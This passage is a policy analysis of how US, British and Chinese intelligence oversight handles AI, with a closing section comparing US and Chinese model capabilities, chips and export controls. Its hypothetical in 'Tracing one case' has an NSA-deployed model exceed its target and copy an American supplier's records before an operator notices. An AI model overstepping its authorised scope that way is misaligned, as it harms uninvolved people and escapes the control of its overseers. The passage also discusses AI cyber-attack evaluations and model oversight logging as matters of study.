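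The provisions on lethal targeting are firmer. Under section 706, agencies would have to label any AI output used in intelligence that might help choose a target, naming the model, its task and a person to contact. The label would have to stay visible to everyone who later used the material. Section 702 calls for a review of all such uses within 90 days and a report to the committees within 180. The report would list the tools, how much they do on their own, and whether a human must check their output before it goes out. The director would also have analysts study how frontier models might cause targeting mistakes.

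Under section 707, the intelligence community's research agency would simulate how the community's use of AI might accidentally start or worsen a crisis. One scenario is an operation that moves too fast for anyone to verify the model's output. The research depends on congressional funding.

Section 709 would require the director to give the president and the committees a risk assessment at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of American model weights, advanced chips or chip-making equipment. The same rule would apply before the United States joined any AI agreement with a foreign government. An AI deal with China would therefore need an assessment from the director, who also runs the president's AI group.

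Section 710 would give the NSA's director 90 days to judge whether the Vulnerabilities Equities Process can handle weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as ways to steal a model or get around its safeguards. He would also brief the committees on how many ordinary software flaws AI is finding, and whether rapid discovery by others "materially alters the equity of disclosure". These are the right questions, but the NSA has a stake in the process it would be assessing, and the bill doesn't require the GAO or an inspector general to check the assessment.

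### The votes and the blocked amendments

The committee approved the bill on 20 May by 14 votes to 3. Wyden, Martin Heinrich of New Mexico and Jon Ossoff of Georgia, all Democrats, voted no. Another Wyden amendment would have stopped intelligence contractors from collecting and selling certain location data. It lost 8 to 9, with the same party split as the whistleblower amendment.

The fiercest dispute was over the classified annex. Wyden had filed two amendments about secret activities that worried him. Cotton ruled that they had missed the committee's deadline, and when Wyden appealed, the Republicans voted 9 to 8 to set his appeal aside. Wyden says that he filed the amendments five days before the meeting, that the majority wouldn't let him even discuss the activities, and that he couldn't remember anything similar in more than 25 years on the committee. Heinrich joined him in objecting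 to both the process and the activities.

No public information connects the amendments to AI. Cotton may well have applied the deadline correctly, since five days' notice could still be late under the committee's rules. But the majority could have allowed a closed discussion of the amendments without accepting either. Any senator may ask to read the annex, but a senator who isn't on the committee would hardly know what to look for, and Wyden can't tell the public.

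Wyden called the bill "a dramatic retreat" from oversight. It would end Senate confirmation for the top lawyers at the CIA and the DNI's office. Those lawyers advise on whether new secret activities are legal, so senators would lose a chance to question them publicly about AI and surveillance before they took the job.

Cotton and four other Republicans defended the bill in a separate statement that doesn't mention the annex dispute. Their main concern is that intelligence agencies strayed into domestic affairs under Biden. The bill would limit the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. It would also forbid the Homeland Security Department's intelligence office from collecting information on Americans, a stronger limit than anything in its AI sections. They also complain that Biden's intelligence director didn't tell the committees about changes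 in intelligence sharing with Israel, and the bill would require such notice in future.

Each party is most alert to abuses under the other party's president, so the change of control in January matters more for oversight of Trump's agencies than most of the bill's provisions.

### Has the bill become law?

Congress had not passed the intelligence bill by the start of December. It usually attaches the bill to the yearly defence bill, as it did a year earlier, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Crawford, Himes on House Passage of the FY26 Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). The House passed its 2027 defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212, as Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reported. After Thanksgiving, the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final version, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*.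 Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January lapses and has to be reintroduced.

Negotiators would also have to reconcile S. 4615 with the House version, which the House committee approved on 20 July. According to a summary by the House Intelligence Committee (2026), the House bill would provide significantly more money for frontier models, strengthen rules on sharing information about AI threats, and ban hiding financial information from the committees. The summary lists nothing like the advance reports in section 705. The House bill would also give Fox the law enforcement powers he wants.

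The Senate version of the bill gives several jobs to the intelligence community's chief AI officer, including tracking attacks on the agencies' AI systems. Federal News Network found that no law creates that post and that it was unclear whether anyone held it. The House version would create the post by law.

In June, the Brennan Center described Congress as "missing in action" on AI. That was a little unfair to the Senate committee, which had approved its AI sections in May, but those sections don't bind anybody until they become law.

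### Tracing one case

Suppose an AI company sends six engineers to the NSA to adapt its model for hacking, much as Anthropic reportedly did. Three months later, the agency uses the model to enter a foreign phone company's network. The model follows a connection into an American medical supplier's systems and copies its customer records before an operator notices.

| Who | When they would probably learn of it | What they could do |
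|---|---|---|
| NSA managers and lawyers | Before the engineers arrive | Set limits, or stop the operation |
| Company headquarters | Before the engineers arrive, with few details later | Withdraw them or enforce the contract |
| Intelligence committees | When the NSA decides the project is significant, or after an illegal act | Question the director, subpoena files, cut funds |
| Armed services committees | Within 48 hours, if it counts as a sensitive military cyber operation | Question commanders, cut funds |
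| NSA inspector general | During an audit or after a complaint | Obtain the records and recommend changes |
| Surveillance court | Probably never, unless the NSA used surveillance it supervises | Restrict that surveillance |
| Privacy board | Probably never, as the operation isn't about terrorism | Advise |
| GAO | If Congress asks it to examine the contract | Report |
| Ordinary courts | If the supplier finds out who broke in and sues | Award damages, if the case survives secrecy claims |
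| The press | When somebody talks | Publish |

Before the operation, the only people certain to know about it work for the NSA or the company. The committees might know, but that depends on whether the agency judges it to be a significant new activity. An official could honestly regard six engineers as routine technical support instead. Section 705 would help if the project appeared in a report before it began, but in this example it could start and finish between two reports.

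Rudd leads both the NSA and Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, and the committees' role also depends on which of the two runs an operation. If Cyber Command does, notice goes to the armed services committees, and the intelligence committees may hear much less, even though the same engineers could easily help both organisations in the same week. The Senate committee already complains that secrecy barriers between military and intelligence space programmes hinder its oversight.

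Section 613 of the Senate bill would bar the agencies from supporting hacking by private groups, except groups acting under intelligence or presidential authority. The engineers would fall within that exception because they would be working for the NSA.

An uneasy engineer could go to the inspector general, because the whistleblower law covers contractors. But an "urgent concern" has to be something like a serious abuse or a breach of the law, and differences of opinion about public policy don't count. Copying the supplier's records would probably qualify. A complaint only about the hackers breaking the company's usage policy might not.

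The law requires that the committees be told promptly of any illegal intelligence activity. After the mistake, the NSA's own lawyers are therefore the first to decide whether Congress hears about it, because they have to judge whether copying the records was illegal or an accident that the agency could fix by deleting them. The supplier might never notice, or might blame a foreign government. If the committees did hear, they could make Rudd explain himself within days. Forcing him to end the project would take longer, unless the president agreed or the majority was willing to hold up something the NSA badly wanted.

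### What AI adds

Even before AI, none of these bodies was well placed to monitor secret hacking. AI models make their work harder, partly because there is more activity to check. An inspector can read the notes of twenty analysts, but a model may run more searches in a night than those analysts would in a year. The inspector can then check only a sample, which may miss a rare but serious error.

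Decisions that rely on a model are also difficult to reconstruct. Human analysts can explain why they suspected someone, even if they remember it badly. A model may give different answers to the same question, and its explanation may not match what produced its answer. To investigate properly, an inspector needs the exact version of the model, its instructions, the files it read and a record of every action it took. If the agency has replaced the model and kept only the final report, most of that evidence is gone.

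When the model runs on the company's servers, the company may hold the only full record. An inspector general or a committee can subpoena that record, but they have to know it exists and ask before the company deletes it. If the NSA runs a copy of the model on its own machines, investigators don't depend on the company, but the agency under investigation holds all the evidence.

The overseers also lack people who could understand such records. Each intelligence committee has a few dozen staff to cover eighteen agencies, and those staff must include satellite experts and accountants as well as engineers. AI companies pay far more than Congress does. The privacy board has lost Felten, one of its few specialists.

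### Would more oversight do harm?

Officials have two serious objections to new reporting rules, that they slow the agencies down and that they spread secrets to more people.

The first objection is fair for some parts of the Senate bill. Section 709 would add at least three months before each export licence it covers, including those for sales to close allies. Section 703 could keep other departments from using agents on intelligence data for a year. The bill also repeals a batch of old reporting requirements as unnecessary or duplicative, so senators evidently accept that paperwork accumulates. But section 705 would require only two reports a year, and it wouldn't make an agency wait for permission. An agency that can't describe the risks and tests of a new AI use probably isn't ready to deploy it.

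Warner's public remark about the classified Mythos test suggests that briefing Congress can lead to leaks. But the reports about the NSA's hacking plans relied heavily on current and former officials, so withholding the plans from Congress wouldn't have kept them secret. Officials with a real complaint also have more reason to call a reporter if they have no safe way to make it, so the whistleblower protections that the committee rejected might have prevented some leaks.

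Requiring each agency to keep complete, tamper-resistant logs of what its models read and did would work better than requiring more reports, which wouldn't fix the worst weaknesses. The agency would control the logs, but its inspector general could read them. Logging would slow an operation very little, and it wouldn't spread secrets unless an inspector opened the logs. Foreign spies would want to steal them, so the agency would have to guard them as closely as its intercepts.

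Section 705 could also require notice within two weeks of any new use that starts between reports. The two committees could share a small team of engineers with security clearances, who could go to the NSA, read the logs and tell members what a model had done. The team would cost very little compared with an $81.9 billion budget. Congress could create it without the president's signature, though the team would still depend on a majority that wanted to know what it found.

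## How do Britain and China oversee their agencies' use of AI?

In Britain a judge must approve most intrusive spying before it starts, including much of the hacking abroad that no American court reviews in advance. In China the Communist Party itself supervises the intelligence agencies. Bovens's definition of accountability suggests three tests for both countries: what the overseer can learn, whom it can question, and what consequences it can impose.

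### A minister and a judge

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 sets out when British agencies may intercept messages, hack devices and obtain records of who contacted whom. To get an interception or hacking warrant, an agency must persuade a secretary of state that the intrusion is proportionate and necessary, usually for national security or to fight serious crime. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must then review and approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect. In urgent cases, the minister can issue the warrant first, and the commissioner must review the decision within three working days.

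This "double lock" covers two uses of AI that American law regulates fairly loosely. British agencies need a warrant to keep and search most "bulk personal datasets", files about large numbers of people who are mostly of no intelligence interest. MI5, the domestic security service, would therefore probably need a judge's approval before using a model to analyse a city's phone-location records, even if it had bought them. British analysts also need a specific warrant to read messages collected by bulk interception if they belong to someone in Britain, whereas American analysts don't need a warrant for section 702 searches.

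However, the judge approves only the intrusion, not the software. Bulk warrants list the purposes for which analysts may search the material, and agencies rely on the full list in the vast majority of these warrants, according to IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). One warrant could therefore cover a model's searches on many unrelated subjects. Under an older law, a minister alone can generally authorise hacking meant to disrupt a foreign target rather than collect information.

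### What the commissioner has found

IPCO is the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson. It authorises the use of surveillance powers and inspects about 600 public bodies, most of which are not intelligence agencies. In 2024 it authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants and carried out 393 inspections. Computer Weekly's *Watching the watchers* describes IPCO's panel of outside technical advisers as a small group of academics, former spies and other experts.

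In 2024 IPCO defined which uses of AI it would inspect. These include using AI to help write warrant applications, carry out surveillance, analyse the results, or decide what to keep, share and delete. Ordinary office software counts if it has AI features. Inspectors look especially at whether AI makes an intrusion larger, faster or deeper. The annual report contains no findings from these inspections. Leveson promised an update in his report for 2025, but that report had still not appeared on IPCO's *Annual Reports* page in August 2026.

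IPCO has been more specific about the data that agencies use to build models. A 2024 amendment to the act created lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as collections of news articles. The government suggested in draft guidance that using a dataset to build and test machine-learning models might help it qualify. IPCO agreed that the intended use was relevant, but pointed out that it could also count against the agency, depending on what the model was for. A model trained to predict which people in a dataset will join a protest could reveal more about them than a model trained to translate.

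The amendment also regulates agencies' access to datasets that other organisations hold. IPCO warns that auditing this access may often be technically impossible, or undesirable because the agencies don't want to leave a trail showing whom they looked up. If an agency used a model to search a company's database, inspectors could have very little to examine.

IPCO also oversees how GCHQ decides whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. This gives Britain an outside inspector for the same conflict of interest that the NSA faces. But IPCO's budget for 2025–26 fell by about 4 per cent, to £15.3 million. In 2023 the foreign secretary also refused to show Leveson certain documents, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024.

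MI5 gave its overseers false information in the Agent X case. Agent X was an MI5 informant whose abuse of his partner the BBC wanted to report. MI5 told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that he worked for it, but one of its officers had confirmed it to a BBC journalist. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), MI5 also gave IPCO this false assurance twice. The falsehood came out because the BBC had kept its own record of the conversations. A commissioner who approves a warrant involving AI similarly relies on the agency's description, and there may be no outside record to show if it is false.

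### The tribunal and the committee

Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can complain for free to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, an independent court that hears cases against MI5, the foreign intelligence service MI6, and GCHQ. They don't first have to prove that an agency spied on them. The American challengers lost in 2013 because they couldn't prove this. The tribunal's predecessor for interception cases never upheld a complaint, according to Computer Weekly's *The Investigatory Powers Tribunal explained*, but the present tribunal has ruled against the agencies several times.

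The Investigatory Powers Tribunal has been reluctant to impose significant remedies on the intelligence agencies. After finding that MI5 had kept people's data unlawfully for years, it declined on national security grounds to quash any warrants or order MI5 to delete the data (Computing's *MI5 breached law with five-year data retention*). Five of its judges have also concluded that they have no power to penalise an agency financially for withholding evidence, and called on the home secretary to intervene (Computer Weekly's *Investigatory Powers Tribunal has no power to award costs against PSNI*). The tribunal doesn't appear to have published a ruling on an agency's use of a language model, and few people would know they had grounds to bring such a case.

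The prime minister nominates the nine members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, who come from both houses. According to its website, the committee can require information about anything the agencies do except current operations, which it can examine only if ministers agree. Ministers can also withhold some sensitive material, and the prime minister can insist on cuts before a report is published.

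The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament complains mainly about its own resources. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) records that the committee's staff allocation had fallen by more than 40 per cent since 2013, while the bodies it oversees were spending £3 billion more a year. The Cabinet Office employs the committee's staff, although the committee is supposed to oversee parts of that office. At times the committee could not do its legal duty at all. Officials approved 15 extra posts in May 2025.

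The Intelligence and Security Committee has published no inquiry into AI. The nearest subject it has studied is cloud computing, which is relevant because frontier models often run on companies' servers. It began that inquiry in May 2021 and delivered its report in January 2026. Both the report and the government's reply are secret, according to Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*. An AI inquiry that took almost five years is unlikely to be useful, because models become obsolete within two years.

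In February 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether it would let the committee summon witnesses and punish intelligence staff who misled it. Jarvis (2026) replied in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, three months before the Agent X report, that the government was confident the current arrangements "remain fit for purpose".

New Zealand's inspector-general of intelligence released a public summary of a two-part review of how the country's agencies use or plan to use AI (Horsley, 2026, *NZSIS and GCSB use of artificial intelligence*). Britain has no published equivalent, but New Zealand's example shows that publishing more is possible.

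### The AI Security Institute and GCHQ

The AI Security Institute tests models before their release, but it can't block them. It has no regulatory power, and companies don't tell its researchers how they trained their best models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute is separate from GCHQ but works closely with it. GCHQ's cyber centre helped it design the Zero Energy test, and the institute's interim director, Adam Beaumont, used to be GCHQ's chief AI officer, according to the institute's own account of its work.

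In April 2026 the institute published its evaluation of Mythos Preview, the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. The same month, Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts had said they had access to Mythos through the institute. Axios didn't name them, but GCHQ is the obvious counterpart. "Access" could mean reading the institute's results, trying the model on the institute's equipment, or running it for GCHQ's own purposes. Only the last would make the institute a supplier to a spy agency, and no public evidence shows which it was.

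The arrangement also creates a gap in oversight. If GCHQ used Mythos to break into a foreign network to collect information, it would need a warrant. But the institute needs no warrant to test a model or pass on what it learns, and the government doesn't list it among the bodies that the intelligence committee oversees. Other parliamentary committees can question the institute, but they lack routine access to secrets. The intelligence committee has complained for years that security work is moving to teams it doesn't oversee.

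British access also depends on decisions in America. The June export order applied to Mythos 5 everywhere outside the United States, with no reported exception for allies, and Anthropic switched the model off worldwide while it negotiated, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Anthropic gave American organisations access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, but not the institute, which had tested Anthropic's earlier models. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that British officials saw a "wider protectionist shift". Anthropic didn't publicly explain its decision. But OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time.

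### China's ministry and the party above it

The Ministry of State Security is formally part of the State Council, China's cabinet, but in practice it answers to the party through two commissions. Xi Jinping chairs the national security commission. The other, the political-legal commission, also supervises the police, prosecutors and courts. In 2022 the party put Chen Wenqing, who had just finished running the ministry, in charge of the political-legal commission and therefore of supervising the courts.

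No Chinese court is independent of the party, and no committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, has the power or freedom to challenge the ministry. The party can still punish senior intelligence officers. Ma Jian, a former vice-minister, received a life sentence in 2018 for bribery and other crimes, but he was not convicted of spying on people improperly.

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with national intelligence efforts in accordance with law". Article 8 requires intelligence work to "respect and protect human rights" and the lawful interests of individuals and organisations. People who obstruct intelligence work face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution in serious cases.

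Lawyers disagree about how far the duty goes. Lawyers for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, argued that "in accordance with law" and article 8 set real limits, and that no Chinese law lets an agency order a company to plant backdoors in its equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, replied that a company could hardly refuse the party-state whatever the text said. Others think that critics read too much into article 7, because much of the law states general principles and the party didn't need a new statute to put pressure on companies. Both of the last two views suggest that article 8 would do little to protect a company in practice. A company that wanted to rely on it would have to persuade a party-controlled court.

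### What is known about the ministry and AI companies

The law shows that the ministry could demand a developer's help, but not that it has done so. Britain's intelligence committee concluded that Chinese companies, including private ones, are liable to be co-opted into espionage, willingly or not. This judgement draws on evidence from British agencies, but it is about China's system as a whole and doesn't identify any AI developer that has helped the ministry.

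The evidence on travel is more direct. In February 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that they would reveal secrets or that the Americans would detain them. The following month The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither establishes that the ministry gave the instructions. The ministry was plausibly involved, since its job is to protect secrets from foreign spies, but a company might also hold passports to keep its engineers away from foreign recruiters.

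In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence operations, and cited procurement records that Reuters could not independently verify. An official of a rival government has an interest in making this claim, and a military office that buys a service built on DeepSeek's open-weight models may have no relationship with the company.

Files leaked in 2024 from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, showed that state security offices buy services from private firms. They have probably bought AI too. Outsiders can only infer whether the Ministry of State Security places officers inside AI laboratories, sees unreleased models or can copy their weights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't help answer these questions, because they cover services for the public, not an agency's internal tools.

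### The three tests

| | What can it learn? | Whom can it question? | What can it impose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British judicial commissioners and IPCO | Warrant applications and agency records, if the agency is candid | Agency staff, during applications and inspections | Refusal of a warrant; published criticism |
| British tribunal | Evidence relevant to a complaint | The agencies, in proceedings that are partly secret | Compensation, deletion of data, cancelled warrants |
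| Parliament's committee | Past activities, and current operations if ministers agree | Agency heads, ministers and outside experts | Published criticism, after cuts for secrecy |
| China's party leadership | Probably whatever it demands, though the ministry supplies the facts | Any official | Dismissal, prison, new orders |

The party has the greatest power to punish, so the ministry is accountable in Bovens's narrow sense, at least to its superiors. But the leaders who judge its conduct also set its tasks, and they are unlikely to object to surveillance that protects their own rule. The intelligence law lets Chinese citizens report abuses to a higher authority, but that authority also answers to the party. Britain's overseers can impose only weaker penalties, but an agency can lose a case in court, and the prime minister can't simply order the judge to change the ruling.

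### Does oversight handicap democracies?

American and British officials worry that rules slow their agencies while China's agencies face no comparable delay. The rules on bulk datasets are the best evidence for this. British agencies needed a warrant to hold collections of data that a company or university could download and use to train a model. *Independent review of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016* (Anderson, 2023) examined a Home Office proposal for lighter rules, and Parliament adopted a version of it in 2024. The change in the law took seven years, while models improve within months. China's ministry doesn't need an independent judge's approval to use a dataset, and it can demand help from the company that holds it.

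This shows that badly fitted rules cause problems, which is a good reason to revise them. It doesn't show that a lack of independent supervision has given China's agencies better AI. British agencies got access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement, while the double lock was in force. The later obstacles to British access were an American export order and a company's decision. Urgent warrants can take effect before a judge has seen them, so the most time-sensitive operations don't have to wait for a judge.

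Oversight also finds mistakes that make an agency worse at its job. In 2022, before IPCO knew that MI5 had misled it, its inspectors found serious failings in MI5's handling of Agent X, an informant, and made MI5 change its procedures. An agency that relies on a faulty AI model would similarly benefit from learning of the fault. China's party inspectors may catch such faults too, but an officer who reports that a favoured system doesn't work has no independent body to protect him from superiors who don't want to hear it.

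There is good evidence that oversight keeps foreign companies and allies willing to share data. Under an agreement with the United States, British authorities can ask American technology companies directly for suspects' messages. American law allows such agreements only with countries that protect privacy adequately and subject their requests to independent review. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) checks that British bodies comply. Without that oversight, British investigators would have to return to a much slower process through American courts.

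Doubts about American safeguards have harmed the United States. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an arrangement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no adequate remedy against American surveillance. Chinese companies face similar doubts. When Australia banned DeepSeek from government devices in February 2025, it cited the risk that a foreign government could order the company to hand over data.

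The evidence is thinner for AI models themselves. The heads of Britain's agencies often tell the intelligence committee that its scrutiny gives them a "licence to operate", but they have an incentive to say this to their overseers. Anthropic's objections to domestic surveillance suggest that at least one developer cares what agencies may lawfully do with its models. Yet the company withheld Mythos 5.1 from the British institute even though the judges, the tribunal and the committee oversee Britain's agencies, so good oversight doesn't guarantee access.

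## How close is the contest, and are both governments racing for superintelligence?

American officials often defend faster AI adoption and lighter rules by saying the United States is in a race with China. They may mean a race to build the most capable model, to use AI most widely in the economy and the armed forces, or to build superintelligence in the researchers' sense. A country can lead in one of these and trail in another.

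### What winning would mean

American companies have had the most capable AI models since 2023, but they keep taking the lead from one another, and capability spreads quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough for a home computer match frontier models within a year. A head start of a few months matters most in hacking, because the country with the better model can patch its own networks and search its rival's before the rival catches up.

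The contest over use has no end point, but leading it would mean more productive factories, better-equipped forces and more foreign customers. *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a Stanford University report that found China ahead in patents, publications and industrial robots. The United States is ahead in revenue. *China’s AI runs on American chips*, from 80,000 Hours, says China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. A lead in use could last a long time, because a rival can copy a model much faster than it can rebuild its factories or retrain its officers. Both countries can also gain at the same time, at least economically.

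Winning a race to superintelligence would mean building the system first and being able to control it. Nobody knows whether the lead would last. If AI systems took over most AI research, a developer a few months ahead could use its system to build a better one and widen its lead. If progress still depended on chips, experiments and time, the runner-up might match the leader a few months later, as it does now.

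### How many months behind?

Most estimates ask how long ago an American model performed as well as the best Chinese model does today. Epoch AI, a research group, does this with an index that combines many tests. CAISI, the US government's civilian testing centre, used nine tests in five fields for the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that CAISI (2026) published in May. Britain's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking in UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Sebastian Raschka, an engineer, uses one fixed version of an index so that old and new scores stay comparable, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*

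| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, January to May 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields, spring 2026 | 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
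| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability, 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

Several of these figures compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. The results are usually similar because most leading open models are Chinese, but some Chinese models are closed.

The choice of tests makes a bigger difference. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind American models. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that developers could not have trained on, found a lag of eight months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private benchmarks may overstate the gap a little, because testers often run Chinese models through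 outside hosting companies, which may make the models perform worse.

Percentages are even less reliable. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent in mid-2026, down from 10–15 per cent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent. These are differences in test scores, which bunch together when every good model gets nearly full marks. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent on a set of hard science questions and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

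Even a gap in months depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an American model that had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December no Chinese model had scored higher on Raschka's index, so the lag had grown to 93 days because time had passed. The newest American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on that index, and Kimi scored 337. On the current version of a related index, which has added new tests, the same two models scored 65 and 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

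The British figure for hacking was an improvement for the Chinese models, which had trailed by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. But the American models that GLM-5.2 had caught up with predated Mythos, and UK AISI warned that this test result didn't predict whether open models would make the same jump as Mythos. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together when it came out in July. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. On 41 real software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target about 20 times, while Kimi K3 never did.

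Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, can also make the measurements misleading. CNAS (2026) explains that a developer can pick which skills to copy by choosing which questions to ask, so a distilled model can score close to the original on popular tests but be much weaker at other tasks. Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a similar point in a memo that ASIS International describes. But Chan argued in testimony to Congress that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese laboratories have published genuine innovations.

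Six to eight months is a reasonable estimate of the American lead in general ability. It may be too low, because American companies often keep their best models private for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the lead for this reason, though that figure is a personal guess.

### Computing power

The American advantage is much larger in computing power than in models. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025 that the United States controls about 74 per cent of global computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times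 more on computing than two of China's best-known developers, MiniMax and Zhipu, combined.

The gap between the models is small partly because each further step in capability requires multiplying computing power, not adding a fixed amount. IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months for each doubling. It estimates that distillation cuts China's lag by 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the gap that the tests find.

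The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the estimate depends heavily on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. AI Futures Project's *Why America wins* reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and estimates that export controls raise the cost of their computing by about 60 per cent. Together, these suggest a ratio closer to six. By IFP's method, that would mean an American lead of about eight months, which distillation would cut to two. Most tests find a bigger gap, so either the top laboratories differ more in computing power than their countries do, or distillation helps less than IFP thinks.

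### Do the chip controls work?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Other rules stop Chinese factories from buying the Dutch machines that make the best chips. Since December 2024, rules have also stopped them from buying the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours, which argues for tighter enforcement, reports that the United States produces about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. It expects American chips to still supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing power at the end of 2027.

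Chinese companies get those chips in several ways. In 2026 they bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and design cards that fall just under the legal limit. Smugglers have relabelled banned chips. Most importantly, the companies rent chips in other countries' data centres, especially in Malaysia and Singapore, because the rules covered sales but not rentals. The Commerce Department has since tightened the rental rules. Tom's Hardware reports that Zhipu has delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. It also cites an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months if defences against distillation also hold.

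Washington has also loosened the controls. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a powerful chip but not its newest, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. The US government approved the sales in January 2026. Beijing then told its AI companies to hold off on buying the chips, to protect China's own chip makers.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that export controls have lost his company the Chinese market and that selling there keeps Chinese developers on American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument has some merit. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's chips, and every company that makes this switch gives Huawei a customer and an engineering partner. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that Chinese hardware was catching up, although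 Huawei's system for linking chips had less than half the capacity of Nvidia's.

By contrast, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) concludes that export controls have substantially slowed China by raising costs, though they don't block it completely. It adds that the controls affect the industry as a whole more than any single training run, so one impressive Chinese model doesn't prove that they have failed.

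Export controls probably slow Chinese developers now and give Chinese chip makers more customers later. But Beijing's response to the H200 weakens the case for selling to China. If China discourages purchases to protect Huawei even when Washington allows them, American sales can't do much to keep China dependent on American chips. The slowdown is also easier to observe than the benefit to Huawei, which still can't get enough Chinese-made memory and used it in only about 16 per cent of its 2026 AI chips.

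### What Washington wants

Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and three days later signed another on removing barriers to American leadership. According to Fudan University, an action plan called *Winning the Race* followed in July, and in November came the Genesis Mission, which combines national laboratories' supercomputers and government data for scientific research. In 2026, the June order and NSPM-11 extended the effort to the military and the spy agencies. NSPM-11 also required the director of national intelligence to prioritise collecting and analysing information on foreign AI that could threaten American competitiveness.

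The action plan's title shows that the government thinks it is racing. But the plan defines winning mostly in terms of wide use. It predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap the economic and military benefits. None of these documents orders a government project to build superintelligence.

American companies are more explicit about pursuing superintelligence. In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that his company was beginning to aim for it, and Meta later named a division after it. The US government therefore supports companies that are racing for superintelligence, whether or not the president shares that goal.

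### What Beijing wants

The case that Beijing mainly wants AI to be widely used rests on its published policy. In August 2025 China's cabinet issued its "AI Plus" policy, which aims to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential uses by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. In April 2025 Xi had told the Politburo, the party's leading body, that AI development should focus strongly on applications. The current five-year plan, for 2026 to 2030, calls on China to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development" (quoted in War on the Rocks, 2026). That phrase could cover superintelligence, but the party's proposals for the plan used similar language specifically about applying AI in industry.

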